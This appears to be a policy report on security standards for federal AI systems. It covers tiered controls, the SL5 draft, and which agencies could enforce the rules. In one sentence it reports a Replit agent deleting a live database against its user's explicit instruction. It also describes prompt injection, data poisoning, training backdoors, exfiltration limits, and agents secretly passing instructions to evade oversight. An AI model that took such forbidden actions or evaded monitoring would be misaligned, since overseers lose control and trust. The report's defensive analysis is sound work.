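Many agencies want one assistant that can search all their records. Under the rule, an assistant takes the grade of the most sensitive file it can open, so nearly every such assistant would be graded high. If most workloads are graded high, the grade no longer helps anyone decide what to protect first. An agency could avoid this by having separate software fetch only the files that the person asking is already allowed to open. That software would still be graded high, but the model and its gateway could take a lower grade, as long as nobody with access to the most sensitive files, such as a senior official, uses the assistant.

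It is also hard to say where an agent's reach ends. An agent that can only send email cannot pay anyone, but it can write to a clerk who can. If every possible consequence of an email counted, every agent would be graded high. A reasonable place to stop is the next independent decision, where a person or a separate program properly checks the request. A clerk who approves 300 requests a day may not be checking them properly. If the email goes to another AI agent that does as it is told, the two agents should share a grade.

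Payment limits can mislead too. Suppose the agency caps B's payments at $500 each, so that one false payment is a minor loss. If B makes 2,000 payments a day and nobody notices the fraud for 30 days, an attacker who controls B could take $500 × 2,000 × 30 = $30 million. The official should rate the total that could be stolen before someone stops the fraud, rather than the size of one payment. FIPS 199 has no dollar thresholds, so agencies could still rate the same public loss differently. A department that pays out hundreds of billions a year might call $30 million significant and rate it moderate, while a small agency would call it major and rate it high.

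C's grade can be lowered with time, but its owner would first have to check that agencies have fixed the flaws C holds information about. NIST accepts that information can lose its sensitivity with time, and a flaw that every agency has patched is no longer worth much to an attacker. But Verizon found that organizations don't fully fix most of the flaws that attackers are known to exploit, so the owner can't assume the flaws have been patched even two years after the last training run. There is also no easy way to list the flaws that an old model holds information about.

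## What a graded minimum standard would contain

No civilian federal rule yet specifies what a high-grade AI workload needs beyond the ordinary high baseline. The three tiers below combine published proposals and are not existing policy. They list only the requirements that AI adds, so an agency would still apply the NIST baseline for the workload's grade. Each tier includes the ones before it.

- **Tier 1** covers workloads with a low or moderate grade.
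- **Tier 2** covers workloads with a high grade.
- **Tier 3** covers high-grade workloads whose data or model a foreign intelligence service would probably want.

Each requirement must address a particular attack or failure. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026) describes a similar approach to the agency's overlays. NIST starts with a use case, looks up the likely attacks in its catalog of attacks on AI, and then picks controls.

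| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 adds | Tier 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | Give each model and agent its own account, with the least access and autonomy its task needs | Never let one agent both read outsiders' documents and take actions that are hard to reverse | Have two people authorize any copying or changing of the weights |
| Tenant isolation | Clear accelerator memory between customers and separate their networks | Use dedicated servers, storage and keys | Use a separate network with no internet connection |
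| Management plane | Require a second login factor and keep controllers off the internet | Isolate the management network; within 60 days, fix any flaw that gives total control | Have a second administrator approve every change |
| Firmware checks | Install only updates that the manufacturer has signed | Check firmware at every start and withhold decryption keys if the check fails | Test a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery |
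| Weights and data | Keep the original access rules on retrieved documents; list every model, dataset and supplier | Guard weights and checkpoints as closely as administrator passwords; test whether users can extract training data | Cap outbound data in hardware; quarantine outside data until it passes screening |
| Logging | Record prompts, answers and agents' actions | Store logs where neither the agent nor the host's administrators can change them | Limit and review each user's queries |
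| Human approval | A person approves each new model before use | Separate software checks every hard-to-reverse action, and a person approves whatever it flags | A person carries out every action that the AI proposes |
| Independent testing | Pass tests that an outside body publishes | Hire outside testers before launch and after each significant change | Have a government team attack the system |
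| Working without the AI | Write down how long the work can wait | Practice an outage every year | Nothing more |

### Permissions and approvals

The rules on permissions mainly defend against prompt injection. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (Mahmood, 2026) cites an experiment in which testers could still use prompt injection to extract sensitive information with all existing defenses active. A standard therefore has to limit what a hijacked agent can do.

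Mahmood, writing for the think tank America First Policy Institute (AFPI), would give agents only the data they need, on the assumption that anything an agent can read might leak. FDD would also give them as little autonomy as possible, a principle called "least agency". Separate accounts, which let investigators see which agent did what, come from NIST's outline for predictive AI. The Tier 2 ban on reading strangers' documents and releasing payments applies FDD's advice to identify the worst outcome and design the system to prevent it.

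Guo and Tomlinson's rule that a person approves each new model guards against launching the wrong one by accident. Requiring the same approval for every payment would defeat the purpose of workload B, the claims agent. If, for illustration, B makes 2,000 payments a day and a proper check takes five minutes, checking them all would take 167 hours, or the full working day of 21 examiners. If separate software compares each payment with records that the claimant didn't supply and flags 5% of them, one examiner can nearly keep up. The examiner should also check a random sample of the other 95%, because a clever fraud may match the records.

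Telling an agent what not to do cannot replace these requirements. Mahmood reports that in July 2025 an agent from the startup Replit deleted a live database even though its user had explicitly told it not to.

### The host

Leftover data in memory is only one of the risks an agency faces when it shares a machine. Guo and Tomlinson also warn of customers who break out of their virtual machine, take more than their share of the hardware or deliberately strain the power and cooling. Clearing memory addresses only the leftover data. Dedicated servers keep other customers off the machine, but an attack on the cooling could still shut it down.

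The requirements for the management plane address the theft of an administrator's password. CISA's 2023 directive already covers keeping controllers off the internet, and the Foundation for American Innovation recommends isolating the management network. The 60-day deadline covers unexploited flaws in internal controllers, a gap in Directive 26-04. FedRAMP's rules already set the same deadline for commercial clouds.

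Guo and Tomlinson count firmware tampering among the most significant threats to AI data centers and recommend a hardware root of trust to detect it. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. They also want buyers to test a sample of the chips, for example to confirm that the server can't read the accelerator's protected memory. An agency that rents computing from a cloud company would have to get this evidence from the company.

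### Data, logs, tests and outages

The list of models, datasets and suppliers is FDD's AI bill of materials, which is meant for tracing malicious components. Keeping the original access rules on documents stops a chatbot from showing staff files they couldn't open themselves. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends guarding checkpoints closely to prevent theft of the model. NIST's outline suggests the extraction tests. Thiergart and colleagues suggest quarantine as a defense against data poisoning. Mahmood cites research showing that an attacker could sabotage production models for less than $100 by changing data on the open internet.

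Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging queries and responses, which can reveal that someone is copying a model. Mahmood would also record every tool an agent uses, every file it changes and its written reasoning, all in a tamper-resistant log. An intruder who controls B's servers could alter the servers' own records but not this log. Because the log would contain claimants' medical histories, it needs the same grade as B.

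FDD wants testers to try prompt injection, tool misuse, poisoning of an agent's memory and movement from one agent to another. They would do this before the first authorization and after significant changes to the model or its settings. Computing for these tests may be cheap, as it was on the Zero Energy range, but skilled people to plan them and interpret the results will cost far more. For Tier 3, Banerjee and Aarne propose that intelligence agency teams test AI developers' infrastructure, and the same teams could test a federal host.

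The outage drill follows the October advice from CISA and its allies to keep a way to work by hand. Guo and Tomlinson recommend software that restarts failed jobs and spare hardware. These work well when a machine breaks, but they don't help if an agency has to switch off a model because someone has corrupted it. The drill applies only if the workload's availability rating is moderate or high.

### The tiers applied to three workloads

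The comment assistant (A) belongs in Tier 1, the claims agent (B) in Tier 2 and the model trained on unpatched federal vulnerabilities (C) in Tier 3.

| | A: comment assistant | B: claims agent | C: vulnerability model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | Reads public comments and nothing else | One agent reads claims and recommends; a separate program pays | Open to named analysts; two people authorize any copy |
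| Tenant isolation | Shared accelerators, with memory cleared after each job | Its own servers, storage and keys | Its own network, off the internet |
| Management plane | Second login factor, unless B's stricter rules apply to a shared one | Isolated; 60-day limit on serious flaws | Two administrators for each change |
| Firmware checks | Signed updates | Failed check blocks access to claims | Sample of chips tested on delivery |
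| Weights and data | List of components | Checkpoints locked down; tests for leaks of claimants' records | Cap on outbound data; new reports quarantined |
| Logging | Comments, prompts and summaries | Every file read, decision and payment, in a separate log | Every query, with a daily limit per analyst |
| Human approval | New models; staff still write the rule | New models; flagged payments and a random sample | Analysts decide what to patch |
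| Independent testing | Published tests, with trick comments planted among real ones | Outside testers submit doctored medical reports | Government team tries to extract the list of flaws |
| Working without the AI | Staff read the comments; a note says how long they need | Yearly drill with trained examiners | Analysts use the original reports; no drill |

B needs the most redesign because it can no longer decide and pay a claim on its own based on a stranger's document. C has more security around it, but its analysts would mainly notice the query limit. A would barely change, and most federal workloads resemble it.

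### The SL5 standard

Several Tier 3 requirements come from the draft standard for SL5, the top security level on RAND's scale. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft in March 2026 and published it in May. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that involves AI companies, data center operators, chipmakers and national security leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

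The attacker has a budget of up to $1 billion and can recruit insiders, tamper with hardware before delivery, break into buildings, pick up radio signals from equipment or feed the model malicious data. The main intended user is an AI company close to automating its own research. A rival that obtained the company's stolen model could use it to automate research too.

The design assumes that some defenses will fail. The models sit in "weight enclaves" within a network that is cut off from the outside. These enclaves are separate rooms or networks, unlike the sealed part of a chip's memory that confidential computing uses. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write programs there interactively. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and anything too large for that limit travels on encrypted disks.

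Each enclave has to fit in one building. Links between sites pass through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. The rooms follow the government's rules for handling intelligence secrets. They have no wireless devices, normally no windows, and double doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind an authorized person. Two people with the highest clearance in the company's own vetting system must be present at all times. Shielding around the racks reduces the power of escaping radio signals by 100 decibels, or ten-billion-fold.

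Agencies and companies can't add much of this later. Builders have to put the shielding into the walls, floors and ceilings during construction. Chip designers have to include the security features before they send a design to the factory, and a buyer who asks after that has to wait for a later chip. Today's chips fall short of SL5. NVIDIA's Blackwell, for example, relies on the server's main processor to isolate its memory, but SL5 requires the accelerator to do this itself in case an attacker controls the server. Vetting staff takes time too. The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

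Version 0.1 covers only the requirements with long lead times. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can keep out a major power's spies, and they say that even the best filters for malicious data are insufficient against a sophisticated attacker. They also acknowledge that long-distance training may prove impractical if large transfers have to go by disk. The company's own security chief or site manager would certify the site, which is even less independent than certification by a paid outside assessor.

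### Does any civilian workload need SL5?

A and B don't need it. A holds nothing secret, although the weights of a vendor's best model may justify SL5 at the vendor's own site. B couldn't work on a network cut off from the public.

C is a better candidate, but SL5's main safeguard, a limit on outbound data, wouldn't protect C's secret. The limit depends on a model being much bigger than the answers it has to send out. At 10 megabits per second, stealing the weights could take days, but stealing a list of 10,000 flaws, at a thousand characters each, would take eight seconds. Limits on queries and a short list of trusted analysts would protect C better. If the government concluded that C needed the rest of SL5 as well, it would probably have good reason to classify the data, and C would then fall under the separate rules for national security systems.

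The closest real case may be the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to train scientific models and automate research with agents. According to Mahmood, the department is building commercial-scale AI data centers for it and preparing huge government datasets, some of them classified. National security rules would cover the classified work, but an unclassified model could still become valuable enough to attract the same attackers, and by then it would be too late to change the building.

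Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5 and warns that AI will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. This warning is a good reason to strengthen Tier 2, whose likely attackers are criminals, but it does little to justify physical protections such as windowless rooms for benefits systems.

No known civilian workload therefore clearly warrants all of SL5. An agency planning a site to train its own advanced models should still decide before construction whether it might need SL5 later, because it can't add shielding and chip features quickly.

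### Two institutes on AI agents

AFPI and FDD both want federal agencies to use AI agents, and both think poor security is an obstacle. Mahmood quotes NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as saying that security concerns hinder federal adoption of agents today. FDD says its proposals are meant to make adoption sustainable, not to slow it.

They differ most on what should be compulsory. Mahmood would have CAISI issue voluntary guidance to organizations that use agents, with stronger protections where the stakes are higher. He is stricter with the companies that build the models. He suggests that the Pentagon could make standards against poisoning a condition of its contracts, and that Congress could impose minimum security standards on all large AI developers within months of passing a law.

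FDD would put more of the requirements into federal purchasing. NIST would update its standards to cover what AI agents may do and how they use tools, and procurement rules would make compliance mandatory. Least agency would become a formal purchasing standard, and vendors would have to supply an AI bill of materials. Because NIST hasn't finished its overlays for agents, FDD also wants interim guidance for agencies that can't wait.

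Under AFPI's least access, B could open only the claim it was working on. Under FDD's least agency, the office would also ask whether B needs to decide claims at all, or could instead prepare a recommendation for an examiner. An office needs both limits because a hijacked agent with narrow access can still make a bad payment on the one claim it can open.

Mahmood and FDD also rely on people in different ways. Mahmood thinks constant human approval is slow, expensive and likely to turn into rubber-stamping. He prefers having small, trusted models watch the agent and pass suspicious actions to a person, and cites experiments in which this combination caught compromised agents. FDD puts more weight on hiring AI experts into government and on a White House task force to share warnings between agencies. It also wants rewards for outside researchers who find flaws.

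Tier 2 adopts FDD's compulsory tests because an agency with few security staff is unlikely to act on voluntary advice. It also uses Mahmood's idea of sending only suspicious cases to human reviewers. For payments, though, ordinary software that checks a few facts is safer than a second model, because persuasive text can't make the software ignore a mismatch.

### Objections to the content and cost

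Guo and Tomlinson's draft has no cost figures, and the SL5 draft doesn't estimate the cost of compliance. Any budget for these tiers would be a guess, so the complaints about burden are hard to dismiss.

Nick Polk, who leads OMB's federal cybersecurity branch, said in July that compliance work was keeping agencies from getting advanced AI defenses when they need them, MeriTalk reported. At the same event, an FBI official cited data showing that the fastest intruders now go from entry to theft in minutes instead of days.

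Collecting evidence automatically would reduce the burden. Guo and Tomlinson point out that ordinary audits check a system at one point in time, while AI systems change constantly, so they want monitoring that reports compliance continuously. A host could record each time it cleared an accelerator's memory or started with approved firmware, and every agency on that host could use the same record. But an automated check can only confirm that a setting is on, not whether B should be able to make payments at all. Polk also said that many agencies are still trying to account for every component and outside service they use. Automated reports won't cover a system that nobody has connected to them.

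A fixed list of safeguards would also go out of date, so the standard should state required results wherever it can, such as "someone who controls the documents B reads must not be able to release a payment." An annex could list current methods, and NIST could update it without reopening the standard. However, testers can miss attacks they haven't thought of, and a pass may mean little after a new model comes out. Results are also harder to audit than a checklist, so agencies and vendors would argue more about whether a test was fair.

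Large cloud companies can afford dedicated servers and outside testers more easily than small vendors can. Banerjee and Aarne spare smaller developers the cost by applying their requirements only to the most advanced AI systems. That works for a policy about dangerous models, but not for B, because a small open model can pay a fraudster just as a large one can.

A better solution is to let small vendors build on a host that already meets the tier and count the host's evidence as their own. The government could also share the cost of testing. FDD proposes a national testing center with help from the Energy Department's laboratories, and Mahmood wants CAISI to offer free tools for monitoring agents. Small vendors could then sell applications for Tier 2 workloads, but they still couldn't easily compete as hosts, and federal work would depend more on a few large clouds.

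Agencies could avoid the cost by grading workloads too low. They have already withheld the high-impact label from many uses on the list of those presumed to be high-impact. To make this harder, software could read each workload's permissions from the account records and flag any workload that can reach a high-impact system. Flagged workloads would go into Tier 2 by default. An agency that disagreed could remove the permission, or publish its reasons for an exception and let its inspector general check them.

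Permission checks are the easy part to automate. Software can't tell whether combining parking permits with travel claims would expose an undercover officer, or whether a foreign government would want a particular model. An agency could also split one AI agent into two that each look harmless, with one passing instructions to the other through a channel missing from the account records. Finding these cases requires an evaluator who knows how the office works and has time to look.

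## Who could set and enforce a minimum standard

An evaluator who finds two AI agents secretly passing instructions to each other needs a rule to cite and someone with the power to enforce it. The government could make the three tiers binding through a CISA directive, an OMB memo, contract terms (including FedRAMP's) or a statute. A good test of each route is whether it could set and enforce the Tier 2 rule that no agent may both read outsiders' documents and take actions that are hard to reverse, such as releasing payments.

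### A CISA directive

CISA could probably impose that rule on civilian agencies fastest. It issued Directive 26-04, on patching, eight days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, although it had probably started drafting the directive earlier. Its directives can also cover how systems are set up. In 2023 CISA told agencies how to protect their management interfaces, and a rule on how to set up an AI agent would not be very different.

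A CISA directive binds agencies but not the companies they hire. When CISA issued Directive 26-04, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* predicted that contracting officers would write the directive's requirements into future contracts. It could take years for the requirements to reach a company already on a long contract.

CISA would also struggle to check whether agencies follow the rule. It can scan an agency's internet addresses for unpatched software, but it would need the agency's account records to see which AI agents are allowed to release payments. CISA can't fine an agency that ignores a directive, so it has to persuade the agency's leaders or ask OMB to put pressure on them.

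### An OMB memo

OMB sees less of agencies' networks than CISA does but has more influence over how agencies run their programs. Under its memo on high-impact AI, M-25-21, agencies must already stop any use that doesn't meet the memo's requirements. OMB could add a limit on AI agents' permissions and require agencies to grade each workload by what it can reach, without waiting for NIST to finish its overlays. Agencies would need time to comply, and they had a year under M-25-21. An OMB memo, like a CISA directive, doesn't bind vendors.

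Inspectors general could check compliance. They can demand the account records, interview the staff who run the program and publish what they find. But a finding doesn't always change much. The IRS, for example, set a date seven months after OMB's deadline to finish its missing AI impact assessments. Audit findings on power and cooling systems led to calls for another directive.

The law lets OMB use the budget to hold agency heads accountable for how they manage technology, but taking money from an agency with weak security would do little to make it more secure. Shutting down the workload that fails the standard would work better. But few officials will switch off the claims agent (B) over a missed requirement if it pays disability benefits and nobody else can. The agencies that depend most on AI are therefore the hardest to discipline. Tier 2's yearly outage drill would help, because an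 agency that has practiced working without B can more easily turn it off.

### Contracts and FedRAMP

Contract terms can bind a company without a new law. FedRAMP matched CISA's patching directive within days, and it can revoke the certification of a provider that doesn't comply. Losing federal customers is a stronger penalty than an agency normally faces for breaking a rule. The government can also sue a contractor that knowingly misrepresents its security under the False Claims Act, and recover three times the government's losses plus penalties.

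Compliance checks are weaker because providers pay their own assessors. Vendors can also refuse to sell on the government's terms, and those that offered agencies $1 deals would lose little current revenue by refusing. An agency that wants dedicated servers will have to pay for them.

FedRAMP can't enforce the Tier 2 rule alone, because the agency decides what its agent may do in a government cloud. FedRAMP could require providers to offer a setting that blocks the forbidden combination and to log whether the agency has turned it on. OMB would still have to tell agencies to use the setting.

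### A statute

Congress can bind anyone, including companies with no federal customers. It can set fines and choose an independent inspector, but a law can leave details to later rules, as the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) did with its reporting duties. In June 2026, the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* still described CIRCIA's reporting requirements for individual facilities as "forthcoming".

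Laws can also expire. A 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed in September 2025, according to the American Security Project, a national security think tank. Congress revived it only until September 30, 2026. Key parts of the law behind FedRAMP expire in December 2027, so the next Congress will have an opportunity to add standards for AI hosts when it considers renewing them.

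The next Congress faces some pressure to act. Keith (2026) reports in *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* on a December 1 panel with speakers from OpenAI, Comcast and other organizations. Experts there urged AI developers and infrastructure operators to cooperate more closely, which is much less than a minimum standard would require.

| Route | Whom it binds | How fast | Who checks | What follows a violation |
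|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA directive | Civilian agencies | Weeks to issue, months to carry out | CISA, largely from agencies' own reports | Pressure from CISA and OMB |
| OMB memo | Agencies | Weeks or months to issue, up to a year to carry out | Inspectors general | An audit finding, budget pressure or an order to stop the use |
| Contracts and FedRAMP | Companies that sell to agencies | Days to months for FedRAMP; often at renewal for contracts | Assessors whom the provider pays, and the agency | Loss of the certificate or contract; a lawsuit for false claims |
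| Statute | Anyone Congress names | Usually years | Whomever Congress chooses | Whatever Congress sets, including fines |

### The data center an agency never sees

When an agency uses a model hosted by a vendor, it may have a contract only with that vendor and never learn which cloud company's data center the model runs in. A directive or memo can govern what data the agency sends there, but not how the cloud company runs the data center.

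| Where the AI runs | What directives and memos cover | What contracts and FedRAMP cover | What is left for a statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's own machines | Everything the agency runs | Equipment and software it buys | Very little |
| Government cloud | The agency's applications, agents and accounts | The host | Suppliers that no contract reaches |
| Vendor's hosted model | The agency's accounts, permissions and data | The service, and the cloud beneath it if the terms extend that far | Suppliers that no contract reaches |
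| Vendor's training site | Nothing directly | Whatever the vendor agrees to do or prove | Everything else |

For a hosted model, the contract has to require the vendor to pass the security terms on to its cloud provider. It should also give the agency evidence it can check remotely, such as a signed record that each server started with approved firmware, because the agency can't enter the data center and would otherwise have to rely on a promise.

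The training site is harder to cover because the agency's data may never go there, so the site may fall outside the service that FedRAMP certifies. But if an attacker plants a backdoor during training, the agency gets the backdoor along with the model. An agency could refuse to buy a model unless the vendor provides evidence of how it protected the training. That wouldn't help with an open model that the agency downloads for free from a developer with no federal contract.

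### Designating AI as critical infrastructure

Two groups want the president to use a broader tool, federal critical infrastructure policy. A 2001 law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. President Biden's 2024 memorandum NSM-22 lists 16 critical infrastructure sectors and assigns lead agencies to them.

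The American Security Project wants AI data centers to become the 17th critical infrastructure sector, overseen by CISA. Under its proposal, CISA and NIST would publish minimum cybersecurity standards graded by a facility's size, the sensitivity of its workloads and the importance of the power and water systems it shares with others. In August 2026, ARI proposed a wider sector that would also include AI models, specialized chips and the platforms that deliver AI to customers.

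Designation would give the sector a lead agency and a place in the national risk plan that goes to the president every two years. According to ARI, it would also let the government identify the companies whose failure would do the most damage, and direct intelligence agencies to assess the threats to them. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) adds that companies could get federal help, often free, including incident response, security software and real-time threat intelligence. Large AI companies can buy their own software but can't easily buy the information that intelligence agencies have about foreign hackers.

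Both groups also expect designation to bring data centers under CIRCIA's reporting rules. The American Security Project acknowledges that many data centers already belong to another sector. For those, designation may only tailor a reporting duty that would have applied anyway.

Designating a sector as critical infrastructure doesn't create a binding security standard. The American Security Project writes that lead agencies have authority to set minimum requirements, but a presidential memorandum can't give an agency power over private companies that Congress hasn't granted. Information technology is one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, yet CISA, which leads it, has no general power to impose security rules on software companies. ARI separately recommends that Congress empower the executive branch to set security baselines, which reflects this limit.

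One argument against creating a new sector is that the government has turned down others. CISA has a framework for judging candidates based on whether they form a coherent sector, whether disruption would be debilitating, whether existing rules fail to manage the risks, and whether coordination would help. CISA proposed assessing space systems this way, but President Biden left them off the 2024 list. Senior officials said space was already so much a part of other sectors that a separate one didn't make sense.

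ARI replies that AI lacks regulators comparable to those that oversee space and faces threats found nowhere else, such as poisoned training data. ARI is right about the threats, but its proposed sector, which runs from chip factories to chatbots, overlaps with several existing ones, so the objection about space applies to it too. The American Security Project's narrower sector mostly avoids this overlap.

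Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told Johnson that the government will one day treat at least the most advanced models as critical infrastructure, perhaps within an existing sector. He also predicted that agencies would fight over which of them should lead. In the meantime, the companies would have to work out which agency to call.

Designation adds little for federal workloads. The American Security Project points out that cloud companies hosting federal AI must already follow FedRAMP's physical security rules, while private operators of power grids and hospitals do not have to. Designation might help those operators, and agencies would benefit indirectly from more reliable power.

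Its proposed threshold would also miss many federal hosts. It would cover the largest sites, as defined in Executive Order 14318, which speeds up permits for data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. B could run on a few racks in an ordinary server room and be stolen from there, so a site's size is a poor measure of the harm a workload could do.

The American Security Project estimates that cyber and physical defenses will need an extra $2 billion in investment by 2030, but this figure is little better than a guess because the organization cites an advisory firm's general guide to data center costs.

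### What the administration says about mandatory rules

*President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, which the White House released on March 6, 2026, warns against reducing cyber defense to "a costly checklist that delays preparedness, action, and response." It promises to streamline regulations so companies can keep pace with changing threats. It also promises to harden critical infrastructure, including data centers, and to "secure the AI technology stack", but proposes no minimum standard for either.

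The strategy doesn't rule out mandatory requirements altogether. Its section on regulation is about burdens on the private sector, while a separate section on federal networks promises security best practices, constant testing and "zero-trust architecture", which checks every request, including those from inside the network. An OMB memo that limited what agencies' own agents may do would fit the section on federal networks. New FedRAMP terms would be harder to reconcile because they would add to companies' compliance work.

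The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) describes the strategy's position on regulation as one of the clearest departures from the Biden administration's 2023 strategy, which called for new privacy and cybersecurity laws. The new strategy also dropped a plan to make cloud companies verify their customers' identities. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds that each of the new strategy's six pillars mirrors earlier policy. These readings are compatible because the strategy keeps familiar goals but changes how far the government would compel companies to meet them.

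The administration has a point about checklists, since an agency can pass an audit and still run a dangerous agent. That is a reason to write better rules, such as a short ban on a dangerous set of permissions, which would not require a long checklist.

Critics say that the strategy is vague and that voluntary action is too slow. Forrester's *White House Announces The 2026 Cyber Strategy For America* (2026) notes that the strategy's five pages of text contain little about how to achieve its goals. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, argues that AI is spreading through critical infrastructure faster than anyone is making it safe. It compares this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and warns that fixes will soon become too expensive. The comparison fits AI agents because their permissions also get harder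 to take away over time.

Voluntary cooperation has been slow too. In 2025 the White House ordered a center where companies and the government could share information about AI security. By February 2026 it was still the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue", and the official in charge couldn't say when it would be ready, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

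### A task force without CISA

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its leaders are Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research office and the government's personnel office, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). None of these four officials runs an office that sets security rules for civilian agencies' computers.

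Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted that CISA was missing from the announcement of the task force, even though the force's duties include working with operators of critical infrastructure. CISA was still missing a month later. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the force could struggle with that work without the agency.

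The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton*, so its report is due around February 1, 2027. As of early December, the force is not known to have published any proposals for AI hosts. The Justice Department has set up its own task force to work with the first one. The department's task force will coordinate civil and criminal cases, among other duties, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), so it could eventually affect how the government pursues contractors that lie about AI security.

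CISA is still involved in AI policy. On December 2, it joined the NSA and the White House's national cyber director in a statement about AI discoveries that weaken some current encryption. The three offices promised to work more closely with AI developers, cloud companies and chipmakers but set no technical requirements, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

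### Who has the staff to enforce it?

CISA lost about a third of its workforce between the start of 2025 and May 2026, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). It had not replaced its chief AI officer, and it had to wait for access to Anthropic's Mythos model while other agencies got it early. The president's budget proposal for the following year would cut up to $707 million more and as many as 766 jobs, though Congress sets CISA's budget. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, says the administration forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials.

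CISA shows signs of recovery. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, told staff in the spring that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people. Cybersecurity Dive reports that he also insisted CISA was ready to play a leading role in carrying out the June executive order. But the same outlet counts more than a thousand departures, so 300 recruits would replace less than a third of the people who left. Axios reports that some experts doubted how well CISA protected critical infrastructure even before the cuts.

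NIST also has limited capacity, and even its 2027 target for the AI overlays depends on having the resources. A standard that required NIST to write every detail and CISA to inspect every host would probably have little effect in practice.

The better plan is to divide the work so that no single agency becomes a bottleneck. OMB could issue a short memo that requires agencies to grade their workloads and forbids AI agents to combine dangerous permissions, with inspectors general checking the account records. FedRAMP could add the requirements for hosts to its terms. CISA would keep the jobs only it can do, such as setting patching deadlines and hunting for intruders. Congress could then write the arrangement into law when it renews FedRAMP, and extend it to training sites that contracts don't cover.

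This plan relies heavily on OMB, which answers to a president who dislikes new rules. OMB can also withdraw a memo as easily as it issues one, as it did with the 2021 logging rules.
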